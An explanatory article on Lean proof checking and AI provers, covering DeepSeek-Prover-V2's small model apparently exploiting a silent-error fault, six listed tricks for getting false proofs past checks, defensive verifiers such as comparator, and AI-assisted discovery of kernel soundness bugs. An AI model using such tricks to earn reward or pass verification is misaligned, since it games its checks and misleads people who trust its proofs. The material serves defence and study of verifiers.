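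People can also judge answers to questions that are hard to state formally, whereas Lean needs an exact criterion in advance. Lean users who discussed testing AI on Paul Erdős's unsolved problems found several such questions. One asks for an "explicit construction", and another says only "determine f(m)", where the accepted solution gives good bounds instead of a complete formula. In 2024 Buzzard said that the interesting conjectures in his own field could not yet even be stated in Lean, because nobody had formalised the definitions.

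A model can combine the two approaches by looking for ideas in ordinary language and then writing the proof in Lean. People then need to check only the formal statement, and the model can still use what it has learned from ordinary mathematical writing.

### Unlimited practice

AlphaProof could practise on millions of problems without learning to repeat its mistakes, because Lean rejected its wrong proofs. No team of people could have marked so many attempts. Each proof Lean accepted was a reliable example to learn from, even if no person had seen the problem or would ever read the solution. As the network improved, it solved harder problems, and those proofs became new training material.

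Training on proofs that the checker accepts works only if the checker is sound. Suppose a correct proof of some hard problem turns up once in a million attempts, while a trick that the checker wrongly accepts turns up once in 10,000. A million attempts will yield about 100 tricks and one real proof, so about 99 percent of the successes the network trains on will be tricks. The network will then use the trick more often, on other problems too.

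DeepMind had to rule out at least one such trick. Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, explained that when a problem asked for an unknown answer, its Lean statement had a blank, as in "the set of solutions equals ___". The developers had to stop AlphaProof from filling it with something that changed what kind of objects the equation compared.

AlphaProof's proofs are ugly and contain combinations of symbols that experienced Lean users didn't know were allowed. Morrison took this as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. The strange combinations were harmless in these proofs, but a system that tries everything Lean allows will also try things that Lean's developers never thought to test. Later AI provers did find ways to get false theorems past the ordinary checks.

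## How AI provers got past Lean without proving the theorem, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 an AI prover received credit for theorems it had not proved. Its developers' test counted a proof as correct if Lean printed no error message, and Lean printed none for these false proofs, even though its kernel never accepted them. Lean users have since collected other tricks of this kind, and Lean's developers have built a tool that blocks most of them.

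### DeepSeek's strange proofs

At the end of April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large and a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the large model had proved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, far more than any earlier system. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems. An attempt earned 1 point if it passed the Lean test and 0 if it failed.

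The small model had solved 13 PutnamBench problems the large one had missed. It often did so by converting whole numbers into *cardinals*, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones, and converting them back. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had discovered during training.

The next day Wang Jingting, a Lean user, noticed that both sample proofs in the paper used a command called `apply?` and that neither seemed to prove anything of substance. *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a long discussion on the Lean community's forum, records how users worked out what had happened.

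One of the samples was for a Putnam problem from 2005 about grids with n rows and n columns, filled with 1s and −1s. Any two rows must be orthogonal, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives 0. If some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, the task is to show that ab is at most n. In this grid, for example, the top row is a block of 1s with a = 1 and b = 2, so ab is exactly n:

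```
[1  1]
[1 -1]
```

The small model's proof had three steps. It converted ab into a cardinal and back, claimed that the result was at most n converted in the same way, and then turned that back into plain n. The first and last steps are routine. The middle step restates the whole problem, and the model used `apply?` there in place of a proof.

Jason Rute, an AI researcher who uses Lean, pointed out that the proof ignored most of the assumptions, including that the rows are orthogonal. Without that assumption the claim is false, because a 2×2 grid of 1s has ab = 4. So a reader could tell that the proof was wrong without knowing why Lean had accepted it.

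### Why Lean printed no error

`apply?` searches Lean's library for results that might prove the current goal, and prints suggestions. If none of them proves the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with a hidden `sorry` so that a person can continue with the rest of the proof. Lean normally then warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the conversion to cardinals left a technical detail of the proof undetermined, so Lean stopped work on the theorem before sending anything to the kernel. It should then have printed an error. But the hidden `sorry` was of a kind that normally marks an error Lean has already reported, and Lean suppresses later messages that such an error might have caused. Here Lean had reported no earlier error, so the suppression left the user with no error or warning at all. Lean also never added the theorem to the *environment*, its list of accepted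 definitions and results.

Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, said that the test for that prover relied on Lean's messages, and thought the test for the new one did too. Such a test would count the output as a success even though the theorem was missing.

Thomas Zhu, another Lean user, first thought the model had found the fault by coincidence. After more experiments, Zhu concluded that the small model had probably learned to exploit it, because the cardinals served no mathematical purpose in the 2005 proof but were needed to trigger the fault. On a simple false theorem, `apply?` alone still produced the usual warning. Rute wondered why the model hadn't used the trick everywhere, since the trick could "prove" anything. Someone replied that the model hadn't been trained long enough for the trick to become its main method.

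Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) report in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the silent failure was fixed in Lean 4.20.0, but users who tested different versions in May 2025 could reproduce it only up to 4.12.0. DeepSeek might therefore have avoided it by using a more recent version. Rerunning the old proofs in a newer version was a less useful check, because proofs could fail for other reasons. When one user ran DeepSeek's published proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because the library had renamed theorems they used.

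### What happened to the scores

The trick made little difference to DeepSeek's main results. Lean users searched the 439 proofs DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, a set of school-level contest problems, and found `apply?` in only one. That problem was in the validation half of the set, so it did not affect the headline score of 88.9 percent on the test half.

George Tsoukalas, who runs the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked the large model's 49 proofs with a stricter tool, and all of them passed. But two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems. After he corrected them, the count fell to 47, which was still a record by a wide margin.

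The fault cast doubt on the small model's 13 extra problems. DeepSeek revised its paper that summer, and users in the same discussion reported that it now admitted the small model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek added in the revision that the large model did not do this. However, it had also removed the bad miniF2F proof from its published files and lowered the large model's score in one category from 18 out of 18 to 17. This suggests that the large model had produced at least one false proof too.

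Lean users disagreed about whom to blame. The mathematician Patrick Massot objected to calling the fault a soundness bug, because the kernel had not accepted anything false. He mainly blamed DeepSeek for not checking that the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute agreed that the kernel was fine, but thought that few Lean users ever checked their work with a separate program and that nobody had clearly told AI developers they needed to.

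It wasn't obvious which program they should have used. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) goes through the usual checks. Building the files in the ordinary way would not have exposed the false proofs. The program lean4checker would have missed them too, because it sends only the theorems in the environment through the kernel again, and these theorems were not there. The command `#print axioms` would have exposed them by accident, by reporting that no such theorem existed.

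While investigating, Zhu found a separate fault in Lean 4.19 that made `#print axioms` list no axioms for a false theorem that relied on `sorry`. Lean did report an error in that case, so an ordinary build would have failed. Catching both faults therefore required both a build and `#print axioms`.

### Six other tricks

A prover often submits a whole Lean file, so it can do much more than fill in a proof. Developers of AI provers have had to guard against some of the tricks below, and people demonstrated the others.

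The crudest method is to add a false axiom. The line `axiom shortcut : 1 = 2` makes every later theorem in the file provable. Sometimes a bad axiom is already there. Rute recalled that an earlier AI prover, Graph2Tac, had found an axiom in its environment that amounted to a contradiction, which its developers had not thought to check for. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched several sets of test problems for axioms and stray uses of `sorry`. Their program flagged 199 cases in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover.

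A prover could also exploit how test problems are usually written, as theorems with `sorry` where the proof should go. Lean lets later theorems cite such a theorem as if it were proved, so a prover that can see the original could "prove" a copy by citing it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted` instead, which has Lean check that a statement is well-formed without letting later theorems cite it.

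A prover can also replace the theorem with a trivial one of the same name. If the task is to prove a theorem called `hard`, it submits

```
theorem hard : 1 = 1 := rfl
```

and a test that only looks for an error-free theorem called `hard` will accept it. Or the prover can end the file early. Lean has a command that makes it ignore everything below, and if this comes before the theorem, Lean finds no errors in the proof because it never reads it.

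Changing the notation is harder to spot. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which one extra line makes Lean multiply wherever a "+" appears between whole numbers. Lean then accepts the theorem "1 + 0 = 0", because 1 × 0 is 0. The theorem passes an ordinary build and lean4checker, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual. Lean also displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Another user redefined the square root sign so that √2 = 2 was true.

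Some proofs rely on `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a question by running compiled code. The kernel could do the same calculation step by step, but often far too slowly, so it accepts the compiled program's answer instead. Trusting the proof then means trusting Lean's compiler, and also trusting that wherever programmers have supplied a faster replacement for a function in Lean's library, it gives the same answers as the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that people have used faults in both the compiler and the replacements to prove contradictions. Some correct proofs also use compiled code, so a grader who bans it will reject them.

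Finally, Lean runs code while it reads a file, and that code can add a theorem to the environment without sending it to the kernel. Users had demonstrated this by 2023 with a "proof" of a contradiction for which `#print axioms` listed no axioms.

Three kinds of check deal with these tricks. The first lists the axioms a theorem uses. The second, *kernel replay*, sends everything in the environment through the kernel again, as lean4checker does. The third compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, after Lean has translated both into its core language. The table assumes the checks run where the prover's code can't interfere with them.

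| Trick | Axiom list | Kernel replay | Statement comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a false axiom | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Swapping in a trivial theorem | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Ending the file early | Catches it: no theorem to list | Misses it | Catches it |
| Redefining "+" | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Using `native_decide` | Catches it | Cannot check such proofs | Misses it |
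| Adding an unchecked theorem | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| DeepSeek's `apply?` fault | Catches it: no theorem to list | Misses it | Catches it |

Every trick fails at least one check, but no single check catches them all. The comparison has to use the core language because "1 + 0 = 0" looks the same on the page whether "+" means addition or multiplication. The core language shows which operation is meant.

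### Checks during training

Training a prover requires checking an enormous number of attempts, so speed matters. Chris Bailey, a Lean user, argued in reply to Rute that replaying everything suits the components of a paper or a high-profile result, but is too slow for a training loop. Another user, GasStationManager, advised AI laboratories to use the safest possible check during training anyway, arguing that it would delay them less than finding a hole after spending most of their computing budget.

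GasStationManager seems right about what is at stake. Nagda and colleagues could safely use a fast, unproven checker to search for gadgets because they rechecked the final ones with a slow, reliable program. A prover's developers can likewise recheck its final proofs, which protects the published scores. But rechecking can't undo what the model learned from a flaw in the fast checker.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, chose something in between for its own prover. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a filter against what it calls "reward hacking", meaning tricks that earn the reward without doing the task. The Meituan team designed it to catch several kinds of cheating:

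- proofs of a theorem that differs from the one set, or has different conditions
- axioms that the model has made up or that nobody has verified
- unusual surrounding code that changes how Lean compiles the file

Lean first classifies each attempt as complete, failed, or containing `sorry`. A separate program then converts the original statement and the submitted file into *syntax trees*, which record how the parts of each text fit together, and compares them strictly. The team keeps finished proofs as training examples only if they pass both tests. It also uses the comparison on proof outlines, in which the model may leave some intermediate results unproved but may not change the main theorem.

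Comparing syntax trees is quick but weaker than comparing statements in Lean's core language, because the tree for "1 + 0 = 0" is the same whatever "+" means. The filter must therefore also detect any line that changes what a symbol means, and it catches only the kinds of change its designers listed. Meituan's prover later proved 97.1 percent of the miniF2F test problems within 72 attempts each, and 41.5 percent of PutnamBench within 220.

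Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers use the strictest available verification when they reward a model. They expect provers trained by reward to "find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". *ProofGate* (2026) proposes a stricter way of reporting scores, in which a proof counts only if it passes a check of its axioms and a search for banned tactics, and if the problem passes two tests for faulty statements.

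### From lean4checker to comparator

When Lean builds a file, it saves the definitions and theorems in a compiled file. lean4checker reads this compiled file and replays its contents through the kernel. This exposes theorems that the kernel never checked, as well as accidental bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for instance when it processes several proofs at once. But lean4checker can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. It also relies on the compiled file having the right format, and according to Lean's manual, an attacker could craft one that doesn't.

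GasStationManager built a tool called SafeVerify on top of lean4checker. It compares two compiled files, one containing the wanted statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the other containing the prover's submission. According to its page in Lean's package index, SafeVerify first replays both files through the kernel and runs its other checks on the results, so that nothing the prover did to the original environment can affect those checks. It then confirms that the wanted theorem is present, that the two statements match and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. By default it replays only these two files, without rechecking the libraries they import.

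GasStationManager ran SafeVerify overnight on DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs. It rejected the one that used `apply?`, reporting that the theorem was "not found in submission". All the others passed, though one needed a computer with more memory. GasStationManager had made the trusted statements by replacing each proof in DeepSeek's own files with `sorry`. This was reasonable as long as DeepSeek's model had written only the proofs. If the model had been able to add a line above a theorem, as in the trick with "+", the same line would have been in both files and the statements would have matched.

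Rob Lewis's *autograder*, a program for marking students' Lean homework, also caught the bad proof. But individual users had written both tools, and in May 2025 Rute called for an official one, wanting Lean's developers to treat any false acceptance as seriously as a bug in the kernel. *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025) reports that by October Henrik Böving was developing a verifier for the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that maintains Lean.

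The official tool, comparator, does the same checks as SafeVerify but also protects against code that attacks the checking process. It runs the prover's code only inside a sandbox, which outputs plain data. Comparator checks the format of that data before replaying the proof and comparing the theorem with the trusted challenge file.

Suppose a prover submits the theorem "1 + 0 = 0" with its altered plus sign. The build and the kernel replay both succeed, since 1 × 0 is 0. But the challenge file doesn't use the altered sign, so its statement refers to addition, while the exported theorem refers to multiplication. Comparator finds the mismatch and rejects the proof.

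Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the `apply?` fault among the problems that comparator doesn't address. That seems too pessimistic, because Lean never added the theorem to the environment, so comparator would have nothing to match with the challenge. SafeVerify rejected DeepSeek's proof because the theorem was missing.

Strict checking can also reject honest proofs. A user found that SafeVerify rejected a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 because the proof used `native_decide`. Rute also worried that Lean might translate the same statement into slightly different core terms in the two files, so that a comparison would reject an honest proof.

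The comparison is less useful when the prover has to supply an answer as well as a proof. If the challenge is to find all the solutions of an equation, the prover fills in a definition of the answer and proves that it is correct. A prover could define the answer as "the set of all solutions of the equation" and prove the theorem immediately. The kernel would accept this proof because it is valid, so a person has to judge whether the definition answers the question or only restates it.

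Some tools try to check proofs without a challenge file. Reservoir's *LeanParanoia* describes a program that searches a submission for known tricks and replays it through the kernel. Its developers warn that it can't guarantee soundness, and recommend a tool with a trusted challenge file for critical proofs. Without such a file, no program can detect that `hard` was supposed to be a different theorem.

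In December 2025 Rute told the Lean community that AI provers had rarely exploited Lean's quirks so far, and that comparator was "at best, in beta". An earlier edition of the Lean manual recommended comparator only for high-risk uses, such as competitions with large prizes, but the current edition recommends it for every proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-written ones.

Another reason not to rely on the editor's blue tick marks emerged in September 2026, when the security company Trail of Bits published a short, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that received them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault behind this affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and was fixed in version 4.34.0-rc1. The company found the fault while testing a new way of reviewing code with the AI model GPT-5.6.

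## Bugs in the proof checkers themselves, and verified kernels, 2026

The AI provers that cheated in 2025 bypassed Lean's kernel. In 2026, people using AI models found false proofs that the kernel itself accepted. One of these, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, also passed a second checker meant to catch such mistakes. Lean's developers fixed the bugs, and in October they began distributing two kernels backed by a formal proof of soundness.

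### Why one false proof is enough

A *soundness bug* is a mistake that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. In a proof assistant, one such proof is enough to prove any statement, including the opposite of a known theorem. Suppose someone has proved both A and "not A", and let B be any statement. Since A is true, "A or B" is true. But A is also false, so B must be true.

Lean has a statement called `False`, which by definition nothing can prove. Any other statement p follows from it in two lines:

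```
theorem anything (p : Prop) (h : False) : p := by
  cases h
```

The tactic `cases` requires a separate argument for each way of proving the assumption `h`. There are no ways of proving `False`, so no argument is needed. This theorem is correct and harmless as long as nobody can prove `False`. If a kernel bug lets someone do so, every statement in mathematics has a short "proof". A false axiom has the same effect, but `#print axioms` would list it, whereas a proof that exploits a kernel bug may use only the three standard axioms.

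A proof checker can be wrong because of a flaw in its logic or a mistake in its program. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it didn't. A checker for a logic that allows this contradiction would be unreliable however carefully it was programmed. Hales explains that type theory avoids the paradox by making such a set a syntax error. The Lean bugs of 2026 were programming mistakes. The rules were fine, but the kernel didn't apply all of them.

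Such mistakes are common in proof assistants. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counted 83 reports labelled "false" for the proof assistant Agda, 74 of them closed. An honest person writing an ordinary proof is unlikely to run into such a mistake. Someone searching for one is more likely to find it, and by 2026 AI models had become good at this kind of search.

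### AI models look for bugs

For many years, people found very few bugs that threatened Lean's soundness. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed in 2026, when powerful AI models arrived. A short spike of bug discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants.

In July Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean's official kernel that was fixed in Lean 4.32.1. According to the release note (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. A program in that position already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug didn't affect comparator, which keeps the prover's code separate from the kernel that decides whether to accept the proof.

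That release came out on 22 July. Three days later Ramana Kumar published a more serious case.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple procedure. Start with a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then do the same to the result. Starting from 6, this gives

6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. People have tested a great many numbers without finding an exception.

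Kumar's Lean files, which he produced with AI assistance, appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. They contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and nanoda accepted them. Nanoda, the main outside checker for Lean, is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the files to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The files therefore contained no information about the conjecture, since the same trick would have proved it just as easily.

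Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains what had gone wrong. The bug was in the kernel's treatment of *inductive types*, which users define by listing the ways to build their members. Here is one:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree is a node with a list of smaller trees attached, and the list may be empty. This type is *nested* because its own definition uses `Tree` inside another type, `List`. Lean's kernel handles this by creating a temporary type to represent lists of trees, then checking the two types together.

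Suppose the container is a labelled box instead of a list. Its definition takes two parameters, the type of its contents and a label, but the box stores only the contents. Programmers call the label a *phantom* parameter. When the kernel built its temporary version of "box of trees with this label", it copied only what the box stores, so the label disappeared. The kernel then checked the temporary type and never checked the label, which could therefore be an expression that broke Lean's typing rules. In Lean, a proof is an object of the right type, so an expression with the wrong type can be accepted as a proof of something it doesn't prove. Kumar's files used such an expression to derive a contradiction.

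This was impossible in ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator, which translates what people write into the core language, checks the label and reports an error. The files got around this with *metaprogramming*, code that runs while Lean reads a file, which sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict metaprogramming because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own, because the elaborator isn't part of the trusted base.

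*Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the Lean Language Reference's note for the repaired release, reports that Comparator gave no protection this time, because the bad label was part of the data it exports and its kernel was missing the same check.

### How the second checker missed it

Nanoda did check the label, but it had a different bug in how it handled *projections*. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a larger object, such as the first half of a pair. It records the name of the type it takes apart, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and Bailey had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug, but the version that accepted the Collatz files was a week old and didn't include the fix.

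The files put a faulty projection in the label. Lean's kernel would have rejected that projection anywhere else, but it did not check the label. Nanoda checked the label but could not detect the fault in that kind of projection. Without its own bug, either checker would have rejected the proof, and de Moura confirms that the two bugs were unrelated.

That makes an accident hard to believe. Kumar thought the two bugs came to light so close together by coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. Attackers can use a published fix to find the bug in older copies, so de Moura advised users to keep both checkers up to date. The developers now update comparator's version of nanoda every day.

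A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro had closely copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types. An additional checker helps little if it repeats the original's mistakes. Carneiro is writing lean4lean in Lean as part of a project to prove that Lean's kernel follows its intended logic. The proof about lean4lean didn't yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thought that finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

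Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs, using an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. The model found several other programming mistakes in the official kernel. Exploiting any of them required metaprogramming, and Nanoda caught them all. De Moura reported these results on 1 August, after the developers had fixed the mistakes, and published a second postmortem, about the bug hunt, on 24 August.

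### Smaller kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thought the trouble came from how much Lean's kernel has to do. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) borrows a phrase from Russell, who compared assuming what we want to theft and deriving it to honest toil. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, while Isabelle derives them outside its kernel from a few simpler principles.

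Lean's kernel accepts inductive definitions directly and provides the rules for reasoning about them. For example, the even numbers can be defined by two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. Isabelle can instead define them using an operation that takes a set S and returns the set containing 0 and n + 2 for every n in S. The even numbers are the smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged, and Isabelle can prove from its basic principles that such a set exists. If the code that automates this construction has a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error, whereas the same mistake inside a kernel could lead it to accept a false theorem.

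Paulson also objected to storing complete proofs so that a second program can check them. He compared it to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, reported that nanoda had caught all the kernel mistakes that OpenAI's model found. Those mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a proof that anybody had believed. The up-to-date nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz files. So a second checker such as nanoda seems worth running if somebody maintains it.

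Paulson's argument about kernel size is stronger. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code he would keep out of the kernel, and he reports that similar features caused several soundness bugs in Rocq. He concedes that Isabelle has had such bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have had fewer, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct. (Kumar is one of Candle's authors, and his company uses it.) But a mathematician who moved to one of these systems would have to give up Mathlib.

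Lean's developers are trying to get some of the same benefit without moving. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel and writing even simpler ones. In August Breitner released lean-inductive-models, a program that applies a form of what Paulson calls honest toil inside Lean. It rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves, as ordinary Lean theorems, that the rebuilt version obeys the expected rules.

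### A kernel with a proof

Testing and bug hunts can find mistakes in a proof checker, but showing that none remain requires a proof that the checker never accepts a false theorem. Breitner started working on such a proof in the summer of 2026.

Breitner says that in his first attempt, he asked Claude to modify the nanoda checker so that whenever it simplified an expression or worked out its type, it also produced a proof in set theory that the step was valid. Each accepted proof would then come with its own justification, so nobody would need to trust the checker as a whole.

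This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow. One difficulty was applying a function to a value, which Lean does constantly. For example, applying "x becomes x + x" to 3 gives 3 + 3. In set theory, knowing that the whole expression stands for a number doesn't guarantee that its first part is a function or that 3 is an allowed input, so the checker had to establish both again before it could take the step.

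*Con-leche*, the kernel that followed, avoids the repeated work because one proof covers the whole program. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

"Consistent" here means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory, a translation that turns each type into a set and each object of that type into a member of the set. The type of whole numbers becomes the set of whole numbers, and `False`, which should have no proofs, becomes the empty set. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`, because the translation would turn that proof into a member of the empty set. For the same reason, it cannot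 accept a proof of any other theorem that is false in the model.

### What the proof assumes

The argument that Lean is consistent assumes that ordinary set theory, extended with axioms about very large infinite sets, is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

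The proof also describes con-leche as Lean's logic defines it, but the computer runs a compiled version, which can behave differently. The fault that Trail of Bits found in September was a difference of this kind, in a function that extracts part of a string. According to its definition in Lean, the function should have returned nothing when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Lean's developers have since fixed it. A similar fault in a function that con-leche uses could make the compiled program accept a proof that con-leche, as defined in Lean's logic, would reject.

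Breitner responded with a second kernel, *con-ron*. He had AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking procedure. Con-ron uses a different compiler and different code for tasks such as arithmetic on large numbers. A false proof that relied on compiler faults would probably need one in each compiler to pass both kernels.

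This second kernel, con-leche, is no help if its soundness proof is wrong, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. This is circular, because people want con-leche in case the official kernel has a bug, and such a bug might have caused it to accept a faulty proof.

But three things would have to go wrong together: con-leche would need a mistake, its proof would have to get past the official kernel by exploiting a bug there, and the theorem being checked would have to exploit con-leche's mistake. The bugs in Collatz and the OpenAI search all needed code that sends unusual definitions directly to the kernel. Such code would be out of place in an ordinary proof about a program, and a reader could look for it. Anyone can also run con-leche's proof through nanoda, which shares no code with con-leche or the official kernel. Running it through con-leche itself would add less, since a faulty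 checker might approve a false proof of its own soundness. Breitner has also published an outline of the argument for people to read.

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included a command that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A stricter setting also runs the four other kernels that now come with Lean and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory.

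| Kernel | Language | Had the Collatz bug | Proved consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | C++ | Yes | No |
| nanoda | Rust | No, but an old version had the bug that let the files through | No |
| lean4lean | Lean | Yes | In progress |
| con-leche | Lean | Written afterwards | Yes |
| con-ron | Rust | Written afterwards | Yes, by way of con-leche |

In October de Moura expected Carneiro to finish verifying lean4lean within a few months. The result would be more informative about the official kernel than con-leche's proof is, because lean4lean follows the official code closely. In early December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the missing theory, though nobody had published it. By then *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, had already listed con-leche and con-ron among the checkers that accepted the November proof.

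### Would a model exploit a kernel bug unasked?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to claims about AI-written proofs, describes two opposite reactions to them. Some people think a theorem with Lean code must be right. Others think a Lean proof doesn't tell us much, because Lean has had a soundness bug and AI systems cheat. The second view is reasonable only if models use kernel bugs when asked only for a proof. In every kernel case so far, people had asked a model to find bugs or had used one to build a demonstration.

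Breitner wrote on 3 December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to, only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky. The small DeepSeek model from 2025 probably did learn to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked. But that fault was in the error messages, and the kernel never accepted the model's proofs, so Breitner's observation seems to hold for the kernel.

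In January, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* could not cite a case either. It predicted that one would become more likely as models improved and as training rewarded them for proofs. Later in the year, two Lean watchers, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on this disagreement and announced the bet in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong, and experienced Lean users who examine it need at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

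Max argues that training by reward keeps producing models that cheat, and that companies are investing heavily in training on Lean. He wonders whether some of the bugs OpenAI reported first turned up when a model cheated in training, though he has no evidence of this. Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects models to cheat, but he doubts they can hide it for long. An exploit has to survive as plain exported data, which experts can load into a fresh copy of Lean and examine in many ways without running any of the prover's code. The Collatz files failed one of the simplest tests, because the elaborator rejected the bad definition when someone wrote it out as ordinary Lean code. Thomas worries more about a small exploit somewhere in 100 million lines.

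The bet won't settle whether models do this unasked. Max would also win if the flaw were a subtly wrong theorem statement, or if a person had told the model to cheat, provided experts took long enough to notice.

Trial and error alone is unlikely to lead a model to a kernel exploit. The Collatz proof needed an unusual definition, code to send it directly to the kernel and a way to turn the result into a contradiction, and a model would get no reward until it had all three. DeepSeek's model needed only a search command and a pointless conversion. But a model that can read the kernel's source code and reason about it doesn't need luck, and by July 2026 such models could find these bugs when asked. The lack of unprompted cases therefore now reflects what models tend to do more than what they can do, and training could change that tendency.

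Outsiders also can't easily know what happens in training, where the pressure to cheat is strongest. Breitner can only report on what he has seen, and AI companies don't publish most of the proofs their models write. The companies could look for exploits by running the proofs that earn rewards through several up-to-date kernels. If one kernel accepted a proof and another rejected it, the company would have a reason to read it before the model learned from it.

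## Correct proofs of the wrong statement, 2025 to 2026

A verified kernel makes it very unlikely that Lean will accept a false theorem. But a true theorem is of little use if it isn't the one people meant. This definition, adapted from Kevin Buzzard's guide for Xena, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

One incorrect way to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is "for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ". Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

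A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original. No kernel can detect one, because neither the formal statement nor the proof term records what the author meant.

This one would do little damage, because nobody could prove it. As with the olympiad translations, mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are worse. Suppose the author remembers to require positive numbers but writes n = 3 instead of n > 2. Lean would then accept a proof of a theorem called `Fermat` that covers only cubes, a case mathematicians have known how to prove since the eighteenth century.

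### Faulty test problems

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for misformalised problems in five sets that developers use to test AI provers. Their software checked 13 versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems, and raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases it proved that something was wrong. Half of these were the axioms and stray uses of `sorry` in ProverBench, and the rest included 79 statements with counterexamples.

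These totals are not error rates, because the same problem can appear in several versions and many warnings are false alarms. The largest set, FormalMath, gives a better idea of the scale, with 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 percent. That figure leaves out every mistake that a program can't prove.

Many of the warnings concern arithmetic. A function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the library assigns a value by convention where an operation would otherwise be undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. As a result, the identity (a − b) + b = a, which a mathematician would expect to always hold, fails for natural numbers in Lean when a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 0 + 3 = 3.

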